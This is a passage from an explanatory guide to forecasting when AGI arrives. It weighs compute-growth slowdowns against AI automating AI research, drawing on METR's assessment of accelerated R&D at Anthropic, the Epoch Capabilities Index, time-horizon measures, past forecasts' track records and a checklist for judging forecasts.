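Automation contributes less to the result than a reader might expect from the headline. At the midpoint of Kwa's ranges, α is only about 0.2, so going from 37.5% to 99% automation makes research only about 2.4 times as fast, even though each remaining task gets about 60 times as much human labour. Most of the growth in research output comes from compute. With every parameter at its midpoint, the equations give 99% automation in early 2033. The date would be about two years later if compute grew 1.5x a year from 2029, as in the running example.

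Some of Kwa's simplifications make his forecast later. He rules out full automation, faster-than-exponential gains and any separate improvement in research taste. He argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it deliberately. But his example of a stall is compute and staff growth slowing around 2030 while developers find no new methods. Todd expects something close to this if AI doesn't take over the research in time, so the model is weak evidence against a slowdown.

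Both models are hard to test on past data. As Kwa notes, AI did very little AI research before 2025, so earlier data provides almost no evidence about the effect he is trying to predict.

### What the companies have measured

AI developers have begun to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. OpenAI has published no comparable share, but says practically every part of the company uses AI.

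AI can write most of the code without making research several times faster. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Even if AI instantly wrote 80% of the code, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast if coding were half of the work. These percentages also measure work by volume, and the hardest tasks may be a small share of that volume. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

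Surveys give direct estimates of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff reported that its Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, while technical workers surveyed by METR reported 1.4x to 2x. People tend to overestimate this effect. In a controlled experiment METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers were slower with AI than without it.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used these figures to estimate whether progress had become self-sustaining. They multiplied three quantities: the return to research (r), the extra research effort from more capable AI, and the extra capability from better algorithms. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is above 1.

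They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Gaining one point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. If r is 1, each point gained must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% to produce the next. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching would have had to make Anthropic 15% more productive at research to meet this threshold.

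The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. If AI had no effect on productivity then and has since raised it fourfold, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that progress is not yet self-sustaining, though they think the effect of each point is growing.

The conclusion depends on r, which would be about 2.1 instead of 1 if algorithms improved 10x a year. The table gives the strength of the feedback under both assumptions.

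| Productivity gain from AI over 16 points | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 10x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2x | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4x | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The feedback passes the threshold only if both high estimates are right, and both are doubtful. Staff's reports of a fourfold gain are probably too high, and the gain applies to people's work, which is only part of what research needs. The 10x figure is a guess. So the feedback is probably still too weak, but it could become strong enough within a few years. Chan and colleagues, who include senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, also judge that AI has not reached the threshold but is probably approaching it.

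Passing the threshold might produce only a brief spurt of progress. Suppose a training method has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. Total compute falls by only about half, because the other stage still needs as much as before. Progress then stalls unless AI can improve that stage too. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where software can quickly check the result, such as making existing models run faster, and less with new designs that take a large experiment to test.

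*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also distinguishes getting more work out of each chip from reducing the share of tasks that only people can do. If research needs every task, more AI labour on the tasks AI already does eventually adds little, and further large gains require the human share to keep shrinking. A forecaster should therefore pay more attention to which kinds of research still need people than to the total amount of AI-written code.

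### Putting both branches into the forecast

A forecaster can weight each outcome and average the yearly probabilities. The table uses the flat distribution from the worked example, with compute growth slowing at the end of 2028. The third row allows for AI that more than makes up for the slowdown.

| From 2029 | Effective compute | Chance of AGI in 2029 | Chance of AGI by end of 2030 | Illustrative weight |
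|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour comes too late | 2.07x a year | 3.2% | 28% | 60% |
| AI labour makes up for the slowdown | 12x a year | 10.8% | 43% | 30% |
| AI labour doubles the overall pace | 144x a year | 21.6% | 65% | 10% |
| Weighted average | | 7.3% | 36% | |

With these weights, the yearly probability falls by about a third in 2029, from 10.8% to 7.3%, instead of by 70%. It would not fall at all if the forecaster gave the bottom outcome about 41% and the top one about 59%, but that would be a confident bet on AI research. In a 2025 METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%.

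The branches are also connected to the amount of effective compute AGI needs, which the average doesn't show. AI that could replace researchers would already be able to do many of the tasks in the definition of AGI, so its arrival before 2029 would suggest that the remaining gap was small. If developers still depended on human researchers in 2029, higher compute requirements would become more likely. The table's probabilities are therefore probably too low for the fast branches and too high for the slow one.

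AI could also become superhuman at improving algorithms without becoming good at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one, because training AI is easier where software can check the answers. Effective compute would rise quickly on the tests researchers use to measure it, but AGI would still require real-world data that is slow to collect, or a better way of learning on the job. A forecaster who expects this should give less weight to the two fast branches, even if AI does nearly all the coding by 2029.

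## Checking the method against what has happened

Two quantities that both grow every year will look related even if neither drives the other, so a better test is whether AI's capabilities changed pace when the inputs did. Around 2010 training compute began growing much faster, and AI improved much faster in the years that followed. In 2024 capabilities sped up again, but measured compute growth didn't. Nobody has seen a lasting slowdown in training compute growth since 2010, so the prediction that the yearly probability of AGI will drop when that growth slows is untested.

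### Before and after 2010

Before about 2010, training compute grew at roughly the pace of the chip industry. If that meant doubling every two years, it grew 32-fold in a decade. Epoch AI has measured growth of 4.4x a year since 2010, which compounds to about 2.7-million-fold in a decade.

80,000 Hours says AI was "famously dead" in the early 2000s, and attributes its revival to insights from the 1970s and 1980s combined with huge amounts of data and computing power. The ideas behind deep learning therefore existed for decades before there was enough compute to make them useful. This supports a method based on inputs and is some evidence against the view that AGI depends only on finding the right idea.

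The comparison can't show how much progress a given increase in compute produces. No single scale measures AI both before and after 2010, and the number of researchers grew as well. Progress also led to more compute, because companies bought more once the new methods worked.

### How the two main measures work

Epoch AI calculates the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from models' scores on nearly 40 tests. It uses the method of Ho and colleagues, which infers each model's capability and each test's difficulty from the scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

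*General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ and argues that the index's intervals depend on modelling assumptions. A rise in IQ from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. Similarly, when the index rises twice as fast, AI isn't necessarily improving twice as fast in any other sense.

METR's time horizon uses a more concrete unit, the time people take to complete a task. METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have little background on the tasks, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could do in two hours. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the 50% time horizon is the length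 at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Fitting the curve requires tasks on both sides of the crossing point, including some that the model usually fails. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take people eight hours or more. Once a model completes most of those, its estimated horizon depends on a few results and on the assumed shape of the curve. The tasks also belong to only about 80 families, according to METR (2026), so they provide less independent evidence than 228 unrelated tasks would.

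The uncertainty was already large for shorter time horizons. On the earlier set, which had 14 tasks of eight hours or more, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. The horizon of a current model listed at "over 16 hours" could be slightly or far above 16 hours. We therefore can't use time horizons to determine whether progress has sped up or slowed since the spring of 2026.

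### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI scores of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record and fitted two connected straight lines to them, trying 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The lines fit best with the bend at 8 April 2024.

| Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, before and after April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.9x |
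| Time horizon, trend since 2024 | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 4 months | 1.8x |
| Time horizon, METR's January 2026 fit | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 89 days | 2.4x |
| Compute of the largest training runs | 4x to 5x a year | 4x to 5x a year | None measured |
| Computing power of chips sold | 6x a year in 2023 | 2.5x a year since 2024 | 0.5x |

The acceleration is probably real, but its size and date are uncertain. Two lines fitted the ECI better than one in 80% to 90% of Epoch AI's random resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra line. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3x to 3.1x, and it could have started at any time from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI's fit to METR's data gave a speed-up of only 1.4x, starting in October 2024.

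The index also fits poorly with the usual growth rates for earlier years. Cunningham and colleagues equate one ECI point with roughly 15% more effective compute. At that rate, the 8.3 points a year before April 2024 imply that effective compute grew about 3.2x a year, more slowly than training compute alone. The later pace implies about 8.7x a year, closer to the usual estimate of 12x. Either a point took more effective compute in the past, or the index understates earlier progress.

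Compute may also have had a delayed effect. Chip sales surged in 2023, and developers may have used those chips for the experiments that led to reasoning models in 2024. Nobody can check this without regular data on research compute.

### Possible causes

Reinforcement learning explains the timing best. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of four data series and tested how well each curve predicted the rest. The series were ECI, time horizons, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

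WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and can't use outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. This fits the explanation, although WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

If reinforcement learning was the cause, progress followed the compute used for it, which was growing far faster than the total training compute that forecasters were tracking. This one-time gain should fade, and the claim would then hold with an even sharper drop. The latest data do not yet show it fading. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year.

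If the cause was instead faster discovery of better algorithms in general, algorithmic progress can speed up without faster compute growth, so a compute slowdown would matter less than the proportional model predicts. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because general improvements should also have helped models that don't reason, and those gained only 6 points a year.

AI assistance came too late to explain what happened in 2024, since programmers in METR's early-2025 experiment still took 19% longer when they used it. In a follow-up with later tools, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time taken by 18% for returning participants (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for new recruits. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher, because the follow-up missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most.

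The tests could also exaggerate the acceleration. The three measures that sped up draw heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision than for software tasks, and a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee. OpenAI found no relation between price and a model's success rate on a set of paid programming jobs, though higher-priced jobs should usually involve more work.

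METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels. If these trends continue, a field that is 40 to 100 times behind software needs five to seven doublings to catch up to its current level, which would take about two years at one doubling every four months. If compute growth fell to 1.5x a year and the doubling time rose to 23 months, as in the model by Whitfill and colleagues, it would take 10 to 13 years. Weakness outside software therefore doesn't refute the claim, but it raises the amount of effective compute AGI needs, so it matters more whether developers reach that amount before compute growth slows.

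*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the faster trend, argues that at least one of three things must be true: AI could reach the top of these tests without being AGI, the fast pace will end in 2026 or 2027, or AGI will arrive in the late 2020s. METR's tasks have become too easy for models that still can't do most jobs, so the first already looks partly true, though this doesn't rule out the other two.

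### A second acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

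The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. If the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI, so AI would be speeding up progress by about two-thirds.

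Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimated speed-up falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers. Other reasonable analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the higher estimate but grants that the results from public models alone could reflect a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos and no change in the underlying rate. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.

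Outsiders can't settle the disagreement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

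If METR is right, a forecast based only on compute and human researchers would have missed about half of Anthropic's recent progress. A forecaster who accepts this estimate should put more than the earlier example's 40% weight on AI making up for a slowdown in compute. It is hard to say how much more, because Anthropic's spending on compute was still growing about 4x a year, so its experience doesn't show what AI researchers could achieve when chips are scarce. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and the slowdown in compute is expected after that period.

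### Forecasts that events have tested

Recent forecasts of test scores have mostly been too low. Todd's 2025 forecast for FrontierMath was far too low for 2026. He didn't expect a score of 97% until 2030, but models reached it in September 2026. However, they were not as close to doing all of a mathematician's work. By that month, AI had solved six of the 50 unsolved research problems in Epoch AI's next set.

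Some well-informed forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one. METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's range, although its lower figure of 1.3x equals his upper one.

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* has done better on this point. Mowshowitz judges the acceleration at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. This is one commentator's reading of one part of the scenario, which could be right about the pace of research in 2026 and still be wrong about what happens next. In less than a year, the project also moved its forecast for an automated coder from a median of mid-2032 to a range of 2027–2030.

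Sceptics who named specific limits have had a poor record. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer the question with some consistency. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said it would take about a decade to make AI agents work, but two months later he described them as a powerful tool that was transforming his profession. 80,000 Hours chose both examples to show that people underestimate AI, so they are not a fair sample of sceptical forecasts.

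Extrapolating a burst of growth has also misled people. Earlier in 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier AI companies' revenue was growing 8x a year. By the end of September, his figure for the year so far was 5.5x. That was still faster than in 2025, but at that rate revenue would take 2.7 years to grow from $100 billion to $10 trillion, compared with 2.2 years at 8x.

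These results are a reason to expect faster progress in the near term. They are much weaker evidence about how far away AGI is, because a forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right that the tests leave out the hardest parts of most jobs.

### What published dates reveal

Predictions by AI companies' leaders can't yet be scored. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected "powerful capabilities" in two to three years, which gives him until January 2028. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis changed his estimate from "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024 to "probably 3–5 years" a few months later. 80,000 Hours finds that every group of experts it reviewed has shortened its estimates dramatically, and that many sceptics now expect AGI within 20 years. When forecasters keep moving their dates earlier, their previous dates were probably too late, but that doesn't show whether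 their current ones are.

A median date doesn't show whether the yearly probability falls after 2030. Someone whose median is 2040 might expect AGI soon or not for decades, or might think every year about equally likely. The 90th percentile, the date by which the forecaster is 90% sure AGI will have arrived, is more informative. If the hazard rate is a constant h, then

years to the median = ln 2 ÷ h

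years to the 90th percentile = ln 10 ÷ h

If the hazard rate is constant, the 90th percentile is 3.3 times as far away as the median. A much larger ratio means that the forecaster expects the hazard rate to fall.

Eli Lifland's forecast for an automated coder, made at the end of 2025, passes this test easily. His median was 6.5 years away, and his 90th percentile, 2085, was about 59 years away, or nine times as far. He put 40% of the probability between 2027 and mid-2032, about 8 percentage points a year, and another 40% between then and 2085, less than 1 point a year. The forecast is therefore concentrated in the early years but has a long tail, though three percentiles aren't enough to tell whether the most likely year comes before 2030.

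A forecast can have a long tail because the forecaster expects growth in compute and research to slow, or because they are unsure of the hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't already. Suppose someone gives equal weight to a constant hazard rate of 20% a year and a constant rate of 1%. As years pass without AGI, the lower rate becomes more likely to be right, so the combined hazard rate falls even though neither rate has changed. To tell the two reasons apart, a reader needs to know what the forecaster assumes about compute and research.

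### A checklist for judging a forecast

- Which milestone does the forecast predict? An automated coder, AI that can do almost all cognitive tasks, and the full automation of labour could be years or decades apart.
- Which series supplies the growth rate? Training runs, chip sales and the installed stock of chips grow at different rates.
- Does the forecast count any gain twice? Growth in spending may already include longer training runs, and algorithmic progress may include gains from larger scale. A rate based on 2026 models may already include help from AI, so adding a separate boost for AI research would count that help again.
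- How much probability does the forecaster place on AGI needing no more than four additional orders of magnitude of effective compute? If the answer is close to zero, most of the probability falls after the slowdown, whatever the current growth rate.
- What happens after the slowdown? A usable forecast gives a date or range for it, the growth in compute that remains, how much algorithmic progress slows as a result, and how much of the loss AI researchers make up.
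- What would change the forecaster's mind by 2028? Chip sales, the share of research that still needs people, and AI's performance on long tasks without clear answers should all move the forecast. Another high score in mathematics or coding should move it less.
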